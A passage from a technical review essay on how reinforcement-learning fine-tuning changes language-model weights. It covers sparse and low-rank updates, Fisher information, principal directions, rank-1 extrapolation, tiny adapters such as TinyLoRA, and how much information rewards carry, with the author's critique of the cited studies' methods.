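SFT has a similar bound, but its first factor depends on how unlikely the example answers are under the model. If the examples always give the same answer to a prompt, and the model assigns that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first factor is about 32, more than 60 times the maximum for RL. The bound therefore allows SFT to produce large gradients even for weights with low Fisher information, although it doesn't imply that SFT will.

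Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why so many weights have low Fisher information. A weight affects the choice of the next token only if it changes the scores of the likely tokens by different amounts. In their example, a sentence begins "She drank a cup of", and a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally has almost no effect on the choice between them. The same cancellation made the matrix E harmless in the 4×4 example.

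At each position in the text, a weight's Fisher information is the variance of its effects on the token scores, weighted by each token's probability. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, this variance was on average 16% of what it would have been if every token were equally likely. After 1,000 steps of RL, it was 4%. Changing a weight therefore tends to affect the scores of likely tokens in similar ways.

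Fisher information is also good at finding useful weights. Before training, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient size. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the top 0.1% by Fisher information, which recovered 85% of the improvement in maths from full training. Training random sets of the same size did much worse.

Randomly chosen weights can work too, not just high-Fisher ones. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small models by updating only 1% of their weights, using 20 different random selections. Any two selections had almost no weights in common, yet nearly all of them matched or beat full training on maths and on a sorting task. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space (about 44 in one of their models), and that each direction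 is spread over so many weights that a random selection can reproduce it.

They also used a learning rate 100 times higher when training 1% of the weights than when training all of them, which may be one reason their random sets did better than those of Zhang and colleagues. So the weights that change in an ordinary run are not the only ones that could have been trained to earn the reward.

The main limit of the Fisher account, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it describes only the expected gradient at a single step. Because Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, the account fits the extremely sparse updates under SGD better than the larger updates under Adam.

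### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues give a more ambitious explanation, in which three "gates" limit how far an RL update goes, steer it towards some parts of the model, and determine which changes are visible in the saved file.

The first gate limits the change in behaviour at each step. RL adjusts the probabilities of answers that the current model already gives, so Zhu and colleagues argue that a single small step must keep the new policy close to the current one in KL divergence. For a small change Δ in the weights,

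$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where F is the full Fisher matrix, which also includes interactions between weights. If the KL divergence is at most K, and F has a sensitivity of at least μ in every direction that the update can take, then

$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F \;\le\; \lVert\Delta\rVert \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

This bound is useful only if μ is not too small. With K = 0.0001, the upper limit on the norm is 0.014 if μ is 1, but 14 if μ is one millionth. Since Zhang and colleagues find that many weights have very low sensitivity, the real bound could be extremely loose.

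The first gate also has to work without a KL penalty, because many RL runs don't use one. For those runs, Zhu and colleagues rely on the clipping of probability ratios. Their general bound adds up the largest possible change over all the tokens in an answer. With a clipping range of 20% and an answer of 1,000 tokens, it allows a KL divergence of about 223, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. They get a much tighter bound by assuming that the steps are small. The proof also assumes that clipping keeps every ratio within its range, but in practice clipping only stops a token's own gradient from pushing its ratio further, and updates from other tokens can still push it past the limit.

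The second gate concerns where the update goes. A matrix's principal directions rotate by an angle θ that satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\gamma_k},$$

where the numerator is the largest singular value of the update and γ_k is the gap between the k-th singular value of W and the next one. The singular values themselves change by no more than the numerator. These are standard results about matrices, and they hold for any small update, whether it comes from RL, SFT or random noise.

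Zhu and colleagues also argue that a step with limited KL divergence will tend to move the weights in directions that affect the model's behaviour less, and that these lie away from the principal directions. The theorems don't prove this, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

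### Does RL avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues first compared the singular values and principal directions of models' weight matrices before and after training. RL barely changed either, while SFT changed both much more. The same difference appeared between two models trained from the same base to similar maths scores, one with SFT and the other with RL. They also found this stability in agents trained with RL for web research, software and other tasks.

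Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own models. In a representative layer, SFT rotated the principal directions by more than 10 degrees, on-policy distillation by about 1 degree and RL by less than half a degree. However, a smaller update usually rotates the principal directions less, even if it has no tendency to avoid them.

To correct roughly for the size of each update, I took the figures from Yu and colleagues and divided the change in singular values by the relative norm of the update, both as fractions. The ratio was 0.022 for SFT and 0.028 for DeepScaleR's RL training, so RL changed the singular values at least as much as SFT did relative to the size of the update. For JustRL the ratio was about 0.41, because its singular values changed more than ten times as much as those of an SFT model with a larger update. These ratios are crude because they combine a norm for the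 whole model with a median over its matrices, but they give no sign that RL specially preserves the singular values.

Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt each starting weight matrix from only its strongest singular components, and called the weights with the largest values in the rebuilt matrix "principal weights". RL changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the weights that started out small, than expected by chance.

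Yu and colleagues made similar measurements on six models with the same starting point. They marked 10% of the weights as principal and the smallest 10% as small, so if changes fell at random, each group would make up about 10% of the changed weights. In the table, the models are in order of the size of their updates:

| Training | Norm of update, relative to the model | Weights unchanged | Principal weights among those changed | Small weights among those changed |
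|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.828% | 26.6% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| SFT, JustRL as teacher | 0.719% | 29.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| RL, JustRL | 0.497% | 34.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.117% | 69.8% | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| RL, DeepScaleR | 0.073% | 77.9% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.049% | 83.0% | 5.0% | 36.7% |

The values in every column vary with the size of the update, whatever the training method. JustRL's update is nearly as large as the SFT updates and resembles them much more than it resembles DeepScaleR's. Six models are not many, but the pattern suggests that a small update tends to look sparse and "off-principal" whether or not it comes from RL.

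Part of this is arithmetic. In the models of Shen and colleagues, SFT changed 92.7% of the weights. The smallest 30% of weights could therefore make up at most 32.4% of the changed weights, even if SFT changed all of them. They made up 31.9%, so SFT changed nearly all the small weights. The bias toward small weights is hard to see because SFT also changed most of the large ones.

Rounding can explain much of the rest, because principal weights tend to be large and need a larger update before their stored value changes. A better test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same size, or measure the changes in float32.

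To show that the starting model's structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rewrote some attention layers without changing what they compute. They rotated one matrix and applied a matching rotation to the next, so the rotations cancelled out. In one of the layers, they also rearranged the attention heads, the parallel units within a layer. They then ran RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the rewritten layers and stayed high in the others.

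This is good evidence that which positions change depends on the starting weights and not just on the architecture or the training data. It is much weaker evidence that RL steers updates away from principal directions. The rotation mixes weights together, so the small ones end up in new places, and rounding alone would lower the overlap. Rearranging the heads moves whole blocks of weights, so a position-by-position comparison would show less agreement even if RL changed each head in the same way.

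### Training only some directions

Experiments that restrict training are more informative, because they test whether the principal weights are worse places to learn. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on maths while freezing different parts of it, and averaged its scores on four tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
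| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half worked better than training the principal half, and about as well as training a random 74% of the weights. This supports the theory, though the gap is only about 1.5 points. Rounding could also contribute to the gap, since a run that trains mostly large weights needs more steps before the bf16 copy changes.

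These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for the weights that behaviour is most sensitive to, because measuring sensitivity directly would take too much computation for long answers. They find that training principal weights works worse than training others. Zhang and colleagues measure sensitivity directly, on a model of similar size, and find that training the most sensitive weights works much better than training a random set. The most likely explanation is that principal weights are a poor stand-in for sensitive ones. If so, RL may avoid principal weights but still change sensitive ones.

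Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the adapter from the strongest singular components of the original matrix and freezes the rest. Thinking Machines had suggested that such variants might improve on LoRA in RL, but Zhu and colleagues expected the opposite because PiSSA concentrates training on the principal directions. Across three adapter sizes and three learning rates, PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed early. Results were similar on a second model.

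The lack of any gain fits the theory, but the collapses have another possible cause. In ordinary LoRA, one of the two thin matrices starts at zero, while in PiSSA both can start with large values. The same learning rate can then change their product much more, so PiSSA may have collapsed because its steps were too big rather than in the wrong direction.

The most direct evidence that principal directions matter comes from *GCPO* (2026), which measures the direction of each training step instead of counting changed weights. Over a whole run, RL updates lay mostly outside the principal directions, but individual steps sometimes overlapped with them much more than usual. These spikes often came before a fall in accuracy on held-out problems. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it further. Moving along the principal directions therefore seems harmful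 in RL, even if counts of changed weights exaggerate how strongly RL avoids them.

### From one step to thousands

Even if the first gate keeps every step small, the total change can be large. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, as long as the model's sensitivity stays about the same. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a KL divergence of 0.00001. The divergence between the starting and final models is about 0.01 if the steps all go in unrelated directions, but about 10, or 1,000 times as much, if they all go in the same direction.

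Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily during an RL run without a KL penalty. They note that it did not grow wildly, but a steady rise is no evidence that it would level off. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the share of unchanged weights kept falling as PPO training went on, while accuracy went up and down. JustRL is another example of how far RL can move a model's weights.

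The total weight change probably stays small in many runs because most of the movement cancels out. In their study of optimizers, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. In SFT the cosine similarity was 0.997, which means the gradient kept pointing almost the same way. In RL it was −0.007, so each new gradient was almost unrelated to the ones before it.

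When steps are unrelated, the distance a weight moves grows with the square root of their number. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 8,000 steps would move a weight by 0.008 if they all went in the same direction, but typically by only about 0.00009 if they were unrelated. That is close to the smallest move that would change the bf16 value of a weight of 0.02, so the stored value would usually change for small weights but not for large ones, much as in the public models.

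This would also explain why separate runs change the same weights in different directions. The starting model largely determines which weights register a change, and noise largely determines the direction of each change. The model still learns from RL, so part of the movement must be consistent. A steady push 1% as large as the noise in each step would be easy to miss in the cosine, but after 10,000 steps it would have moved a weight as far as the noise had.

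## Whether the updates themselves have low rank

RL updates have nearly full rank if every nonzero singular value counts equally, but a much lower rank if stronger directions count for more. Mukherjee and colleagues measured ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they compared. However, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest direction of each matrix's update, amplified about fivefold, reproduces almost all of the improvement in reasoning. These results are compatible because that direction, though unusually useful, makes up only about 4% of the update's squared norm.

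### Counting directions

Suppose an update has one singular value of 1 and 999 singular values of 0.01. Its numerical rank is 1,000 at any tolerance below 0.01, but the first direction accounts for 1/(1 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 91%, of the squared norm. The update can fairly be called either full-rank or almost rank 1.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared several measures of rank on real updates and on random matrices of the same shape. The table gives four of these measures, as percentages of the maximum rank, for the example above, for an SFT update to a model with 0.5 billion weights, and for random noise.

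| Measure | Example | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank (how evenly the singular values are spread) | 72% | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared norm | 0.1% | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank (squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value) | 0.1% | 9.7% | 43.6% |

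The count in the first row is nearly the same for the SFT update and for noise, while the stable rank is 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. Even measures with similar names can give different results. The entropy effective rank of the example is about 720, but some researchers calculate it from squared singular values, which gives 2.5.

The ranks above 99% that Mukherjee and colleagues report are therefore about what a random matrix would have. They come from two RL models and two models trained with preference methods. Altaf points out that the paper doesn't state a tolerance.

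### Where the small singular values come from

Rounding can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one. A matrix has low rank only if all its rows are exact linear combinations of a few rows, and rounding can break this relationship because it changes each entry separately. If rounding erased the twelve off-diagonal entries of the 4×4 matrix E, only 0.1 times the identity would remain, and the rank would rise from 1 to 4.

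Altaf looked for this effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In the RL update, 92% of the singular values passed the 1% threshold, but only 3% were larger than simulated rounding errors could produce. The simulation probably overstates the rounding, since 52% of the stored weights had not changed. Still, the 92% count is a poor measure of how many directions RL used.

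Gradient noise would add small singular values even without rounding. The gradient from a single token is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as support for the idea that one direction dominates RL updates. But training adds up the gradients from many tokens, and a sum of rank-1 matrices can have any rank. The same reasoning would apply to SFT.

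A concentrated update also need not reflect anything the model learned. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences, and another on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half. The first model learned to prefer the better answers and the second did not, yet their updates had almost the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum). Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated updates.

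### Keeping only the strongest direction

Cai and colleagues tested the strongest direction by its effect on the model. Their main experiments covered eight models and seven training methods: five RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant called DAPO, along with SFT and distillation. For each weight matrix they split the update into its singular components and kept only the strongest:

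$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)} = \alpha\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\sigma_1}.$$

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and u₁ and v₁ are the directions it connects. The factor α scales the component up to match the norm of the full update. The researchers then added the result to the starting model and tested it on six sets of problems, mostly in maths.

On average, the rank-1 models reached 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, which slightly overstates the result. If RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-1 model with 99% of the final accuracy scores 79.2%, so it has recovered 96% of the gain. That is still striking, and it isn't limited to maths. When a model was trained to play a simple form of poker against itself, the rank-1 version won 62% of its games against another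 model, compared with 65% for the full version.

The scaling matters a great deal, though. For the DAPO model in their comparison of training methods, the strongest direction had 19.3% of the update's norm, or 3.7% of its squared norm. This gives a stable rank of about 27, compared with about 170 for SFT. Altaf's figure for the RL stage of OLMo 2 also works out at about 27, out of a maximum of 2,048. So RL updates are concentrated, but far less than in the example, where the figure was 91%. To match the full norm, Cai and colleagues had to make the strongest direction about five times as strong as RL had made it. Performance peaked at roughly 70% of that strength.

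Cai and colleagues also tested other directions individually, and several of those with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest direction did.

### Is this special to RL?

Cai and colleagues found that SFT and distillation fail the same test, and concluded that rank-1 dominance is distinctive of RL. They later tested DPO and on-policy distillation, which gave intermediate results. The table orders the methods by update size and gives accuracy on 500 competition maths problems as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

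| Training | Average norm of update | Strongest direction's share of the norm | Accuracy kept, rank 1 | Accuracy kept, strongest half of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a teacher's text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 80.25% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 88.25% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

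The rank-1 model keeps more accuracy when the update is smaller. This makes the comparison between SFT and RL hard to interpret, because the test puts the whole norm of the update into one direction, and the SFT update was about 1,000 times larger than the RL update. The SFT run also used a learning rate ten times higher.

The rank-1 SFT model solved almost none of the problems, even though its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, could already solve most problems of this kind. The most likely explanation is that such a large change in one direction broke the model. A fairer test would compare SFT and RL updates of the same norm, or try the SFT direction at several lower strengths.

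It is also strange that keeping the strongest 90% of directions left the SFT model with less than half its accuracy (46.75%). When Altaf removed the weakest 17% of directions from the post-training update of a smaller Qwen3 model, its score on 300 grade-school maths problems didn't measurably change. The two models were trained differently, but Altaf's result shows that weak directions aren't always essential outside RL.

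Maths scores can also miss losses in other abilities. Ye and colleagues used the same method to make rank-1 versions of five models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then tested those other abilities. For a 32-billion-weight model trained with DAPO, accuracy at following instructions fell from 53.4% to 46.7%, and the score on a safety test fell from 86.6% to 82.2%. Most of the other models showed similar losses. Ye and colleagues infer that the weaker directions preserve the model's general abilities. But the starting model has those abilities without any update, so amplifying the strongest direction may have damaged them. Testing that direction at its original strength would help separate the two explanations.

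### Movement in a straight line

Cai and colleagues also claim that the strongest direction changes linearly during training. They fitted its position at each checkpoint to the model's accuracy at that checkpoint, and report an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weak evidence because each direction has thousands of coordinates, usually far more than there are checkpoints, in which case their fitting method gives an R² close to 1 even for random directions.

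Extrapolation is a better test. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of training to predict the final rank-1 update. With DAPO, the predicted update raised the average score from 46.3 to 53.3, almost matching the full run's 53.4. With GRPO it closed about two thirds of the remaining gap, and with another algorithm, RLOO, about half.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "rank-1" in a different sense for its extrapolation. It treats all the weights of a matrix as one long list and finds the line along which that list moves during training. The update along this line can have any rank as a matrix. For example, all multiples of the identity matrix lie on a single line, but every nonzero multiple has full rank.

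In 500-step GRPO runs on three models, the position along the line grew almost linearly with the number of steps, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. In one representative matrix, the main direction accounted for 81% of the variance among the top five directions.

These figures also need to be compared with a noise baseline. Each point on a random walk includes all the earlier steps, so the walk appears to have a main direction even when the direction of each step is random. With very many dimensions, a purely random walk would give a share of about 84% and an R² of about 0.96.

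However, noise can't easily explain why the extrapolation works. Using only the first 75 steps of Qwen3-4B's run, Wei and colleagues predicted weights for step 100 that scored 79.6% and weights for step 500 that scored 85.6%, compared with 85.5% for the real run. Random movement would not keep improving the model like this, so the updates must have a consistent component.

The line stops being useful if it is extended too far. At step 1,000, the prediction for Qwen3-4B scored 73.6%, and a prediction from the first 125 steps scored 50.9%, below the untrained model's 64.0%. The real runs ended at step 500, so it is unclear whether the weights would have changed direction or stopped moving with longer training.

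Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, partly failed to replicate the linear pattern. They used ten checkpoints to predict the rank-1 part of the updates at the next five. In four models, more than half of the predictions had an R² below zero, so they were worse than guessing the average of the values to be predicted. A straight line is therefore unreliable for many individual matrices. The result doesn't rule out a linear trend, because a small error can produce a negative R² when the true values barely change.

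Two studies also conflict on how RL differs from SFT, and the conflict is unresolved. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most individual weights move almost linearly in RL, while linear fits for SFT from the same base model typically have an R² of around 0.4, roughly what a random walk would give. The gradient measurements in the study of Adam and SGD suggest the opposite, since SFT gradients kept pointing the same way and RL gradients did not. A consistent gradient component too weak to detect in any one step could explain why weights move linearly in RL, but not why they appear to move less linearly in SFT.

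### Why GRPO might concentrate its updates

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that low rank follows from how GRPO assigns credit. For R answers to one prompt, they write the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\hat A_i\,\psi_i,$$

where ψᵢ is the direction in weight space that makes answer i more likely. They prove that the advantages sum to zero and that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Each answer therefore contributes one direction and one number.

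They then conjecture that answers to the same prompt have similar ψᵢ, and that this similarity and the zero sum together concentrate the gradient in about two directions. They don't prove this part. The zero sum alone isn't enough, because multiplying independent directions by nonzero numbers leaves them independent.

The evidence comes from a 4-billion-weight model training on grade-school maths. Stacking the gradients from groups of 2, 4 or 8 answers gave an effective rank of about 2 each time. Two gradients can't have an effective rank above 2, so only the larger groups show that the gradients are concentrated in a few directions. More importantly, each direction is a whole matrix of weight changes, which can have full rank by itself. Other prompts can also push the weights in other directions. The result therefore doesn't imply that the final update has low rank.

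A more careful experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, does point to the advantages as a cause. They trained eight models in four ways, each adding something to the one before:

1. SFT on given answers.
2. SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected in advance.
3. The same collection with the group's average reward subtracted, so that wrong answers count against the model.
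4. GRPO, with fresh answers throughout training.

With the first two methods, the effective rank rose at moderate learning rates after about 25 steps. With the last two, it fell at every learning rate tested. Subtracting the average accounted for this difference, while switching to the model's own answers did not. This is evidence against Cai and colleagues' suggestion that on-policy data is a main reason for the low effective rank of RL updates. However, Liu and colleagues trained only adapters with a maximum rank of 16, and training without that restriction might give different results.

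In unrestricted RL, a low-rank change is enough to improve maths scores, at least in the runs that Cai and colleagues tested, but the whole update is not well described as low-rank. This is a problem for the smallest-modification hypothesis if "smallest" means lowest rank, because training produces a higher-rank change even though a rank-1 change to each matrix gives almost the same score. Rounding may account for some of the 96% of the squared norm that lies outside the rank-1 change, so the same measurement on float32 weights could give a lower percentage.

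## How few trainable numbers are enough

Cai and colleagues got their rank-1 updates from training runs in which every weight could change. A harder test is to restrict training from the start and see whether RL still improves performance. On maths tasks, it usually does. A rank-1 adapter often does as well as full fine-tuning, and in one experiment, training just 13 numbers produced most of the measured improvement. These results concern how many trainable numbers a task needs, and don't show what training does when more are available. The usual explanation is that rewards carry very little information, which limits how much a model can learn from them but doesn't determine what it learns.

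### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. They avoided Qwen models for this test because Qwen's pretraining included data meant to improve maths, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. They used a basic policy gradient algorithm that, like GRPO, subtracted each group's average reward.

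Putting a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix in this model gives about 3 million trainable numbers, or 0.04% of the total. Training only these numbers reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both datasets, within the noise of RL.

The best learning rate for an adapter was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so testing both at the same rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines therefore tried a range of rates for each set-up and compared the best results. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, and the learning curves were again almost identical across ranks. The adapter runs and the full run also changed the model's answers in similar ways, making them longer, with more checking and backtracking.

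In SFT on large datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. The placement of the adapters also mattered. In both SFT and RL, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters with about the same number of trainable parameters on the feed-forward matrices.

Hugging Face reproduced Thinking Machines' main RL result on a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, the training reward of a rank-1 adapter followed the same curve as that of full fine-tuning.

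Adapters can also compete with fully trained public models. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. They used the datasets from five public models that other teams had made by training the same starting model with full RL. The starting model averaged 41.2% on six tests, the five public models 41.6% to 48.7%, and the adapter versions 48.2% to 50.6%. Four of the five adapter versions beat their counterparts. However, the adapter scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours the adapters. Some of the tests also have only 30 problems, so one problem can move the six-test average by more than half a point.

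### Thirteen numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA needs millions of trainable numbers in a large model, because each adapter has one number for every row and column of its matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single number. It restricts the update to each matrix to the form

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

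U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions of the original matrix and their singular values. The main experiments kept only the top two directions, so each P_i, a fixed random matrix, is 2×2. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. In the simplest arrangement, each trainable number scales a fixed random change to every matrix in a group.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, tried several learning rates for each adapter size, and averaged over three random seeds. Training one number with RL raised accuracy by about 4 points from a reported 76%. Training 13 numbers raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

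In bf16, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as the instruction "Let's think step by step". An update that small is very unlikely to teach a model arithmetic it didn't know. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

The comparison with SFT is the strongest evidence so far that RL needs fewer trainable numbers than SFT, since both used the same model and task. But the SFT runs trained on solutions that the model hadn't written, so the difference could come from the source of the text rather than the reward. A fairer control would be SFT on the model's own correct answers, with the same 13 trainable numbers.

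Morris and colleagues also trained models on harder problems and tested them on six sets of maths questions. The last column below shows what share of full fine-tuning's average gain each adapter recovered.

| Starting model | Trainable numbers | GSM8K | 500 competition problems | Average of six tests | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | 0% |
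| | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all (7.6 billion) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all (3.1 billion) | 87.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 70% |
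| | all (7.6 billion) | 90.2 | 80.2 | 59.5 | 100% |

Training a few hundred numbers recovers most of the gain from full training in all three models. Training 13 does so only in the 7-billion-weight instruction model, where it recovers two-thirds of the gain. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper by another team, so small differences in testing could distort these shares.

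Tiny adapters improve Llama models less than Qwen models. With 100 trainable numbers, a 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%. With fewer than five numbers, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trainable numbers as Llama for the same performance, and mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of full fine-tuning, which matches what Aghajanyan and colleagues found for SFT.

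### How much of the gain is format?

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a starting score of 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. Measured from that score, the improvement from training 13 numbers is less than 4 points instead of 15.

The more likely explanation is that the two tests used different prompts or different rules for extracting the final answer, and that the model often lost marks in one of them for reasons unrelated to maths. In that case, around 12 of the 15 points could come from learning to answer in the expected way, and SFT's 83% would be below what the untrained model can achieve with a suitable prompt. Someone may instead have copied the wrong figure, since the 76.0 in the table belongs to the 3-billion-weight model. This seems unlikely, because the run with one trainable number improved on its starting point and still reached only about 80%.

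This doesn't fully explain the improvement on harder competition problems, where training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%. But the format and length of answers could account for part of that gain too. During this training, runs with more trainable numbers tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) tested the role of format more directly in a later version of *Tina*. They removed the reward for accuracy and kept only rewards for features such as the right tags, visible reasoning steps and a lack of repetition. The best checkpoint averaged 50.6% on the six tests, about 9 points above the starting model, and took 850 training steps. The run that also rewarded accuracy averaged 49.5% after 500 steps.

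Wang and colleagues conclude that adapters mostly teach the model a format for its reasoning and leave its knowledge unchanged. Their experiment supports this for one small model that was already good at reasoning. That model had been trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger one, so RL may have had little left to teach it except how to present its answers and when to stop.

### Copying an RL model from 100 problems

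Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a small adapter can reproduce the result of full RL. They took four public models trained with full RL and had each one answer 100 randomly chosen problems. They added a rank-32 adapter to the attention matrices of each starting model and trained the adapter to match the corresponding RL model's probabilities at every token. All four adapted models matched the accuracy of their RL counterparts on GSM8K and on 500 competition problems.

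These adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many trainable numbers as the model had weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, that is still about 20 million numbers, more than a million times as many as in the smallest TinyLoRA runs. Each of the 100 problems also provides a lot of information, because the RL model's probabilities give the adapter a detailed target at every token of every answer.

The experiment shows that a low-rank change is enough to reproduce the maths improvement from full RL. Akgül and colleagues also say that the adapter captures the entire change in the model's output distribution, but matching accuracy on two maths tests does not establish this, since two models can score the same and behave differently elsewhere.

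This result also shows why we should distinguish between holding a solution and finding it. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters did worse than other adapters when trained with RL, yet here they were enough to copy what a model had already learned through RL. The models and ranks differ, so the comparison is loose, but an adapter may be able to hold a good update that is hard to find by training that adapter with RL.

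### Counting the bits in a reward

Thinking Machines expected rank 1 to be enough because pass-or-fail rewards contain little information, at most one bit per answer. They trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards for the whole run contained at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million numbers, almost ten times as many, which should be more than enough to store that information. An SFT example, by contrast, contains around one bit per token, so a 1,000-token solution could provide a thousand times as much information as a pass-or-fail reward.

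The argument can be made precise. In the basic policy gradient, each answer contributes an update G, which is its advantage Â multiplied by the direction that makes the answer more likely. That direction depends on the model and the answer it happened to sample, but not on the answer's score. Only the advantage Â can therefore carry information about the reward function R:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\hat A).$$

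The left side is the number of bits that the update reveals about R, given everything earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If the advantage can take B values, its entropy is at most log₂B bits.

The result of each answer often carries less than one bit of information. If a model gets a problem right 90% of the time, each result carries about 0.47 bits. If it always succeeds or always fails, the results carry none. Thinking Machines notes that the bound may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A system that learns to predict its environment, for example, can extract much more information from each episode.

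On the same grounds, they predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training used about 5.3 million answers. Trying this would be a much stronger test than runs on a single maths dataset.

The TinyLoRA result suggests that the upper bound is far too high. Three passes over 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four answers each, provide at most 90,000 bits of reward. The 13 trained numbers hold only 208 bits in bf16, so reaching 91% did not require most of the available information.

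### Does more information require a higher rank?

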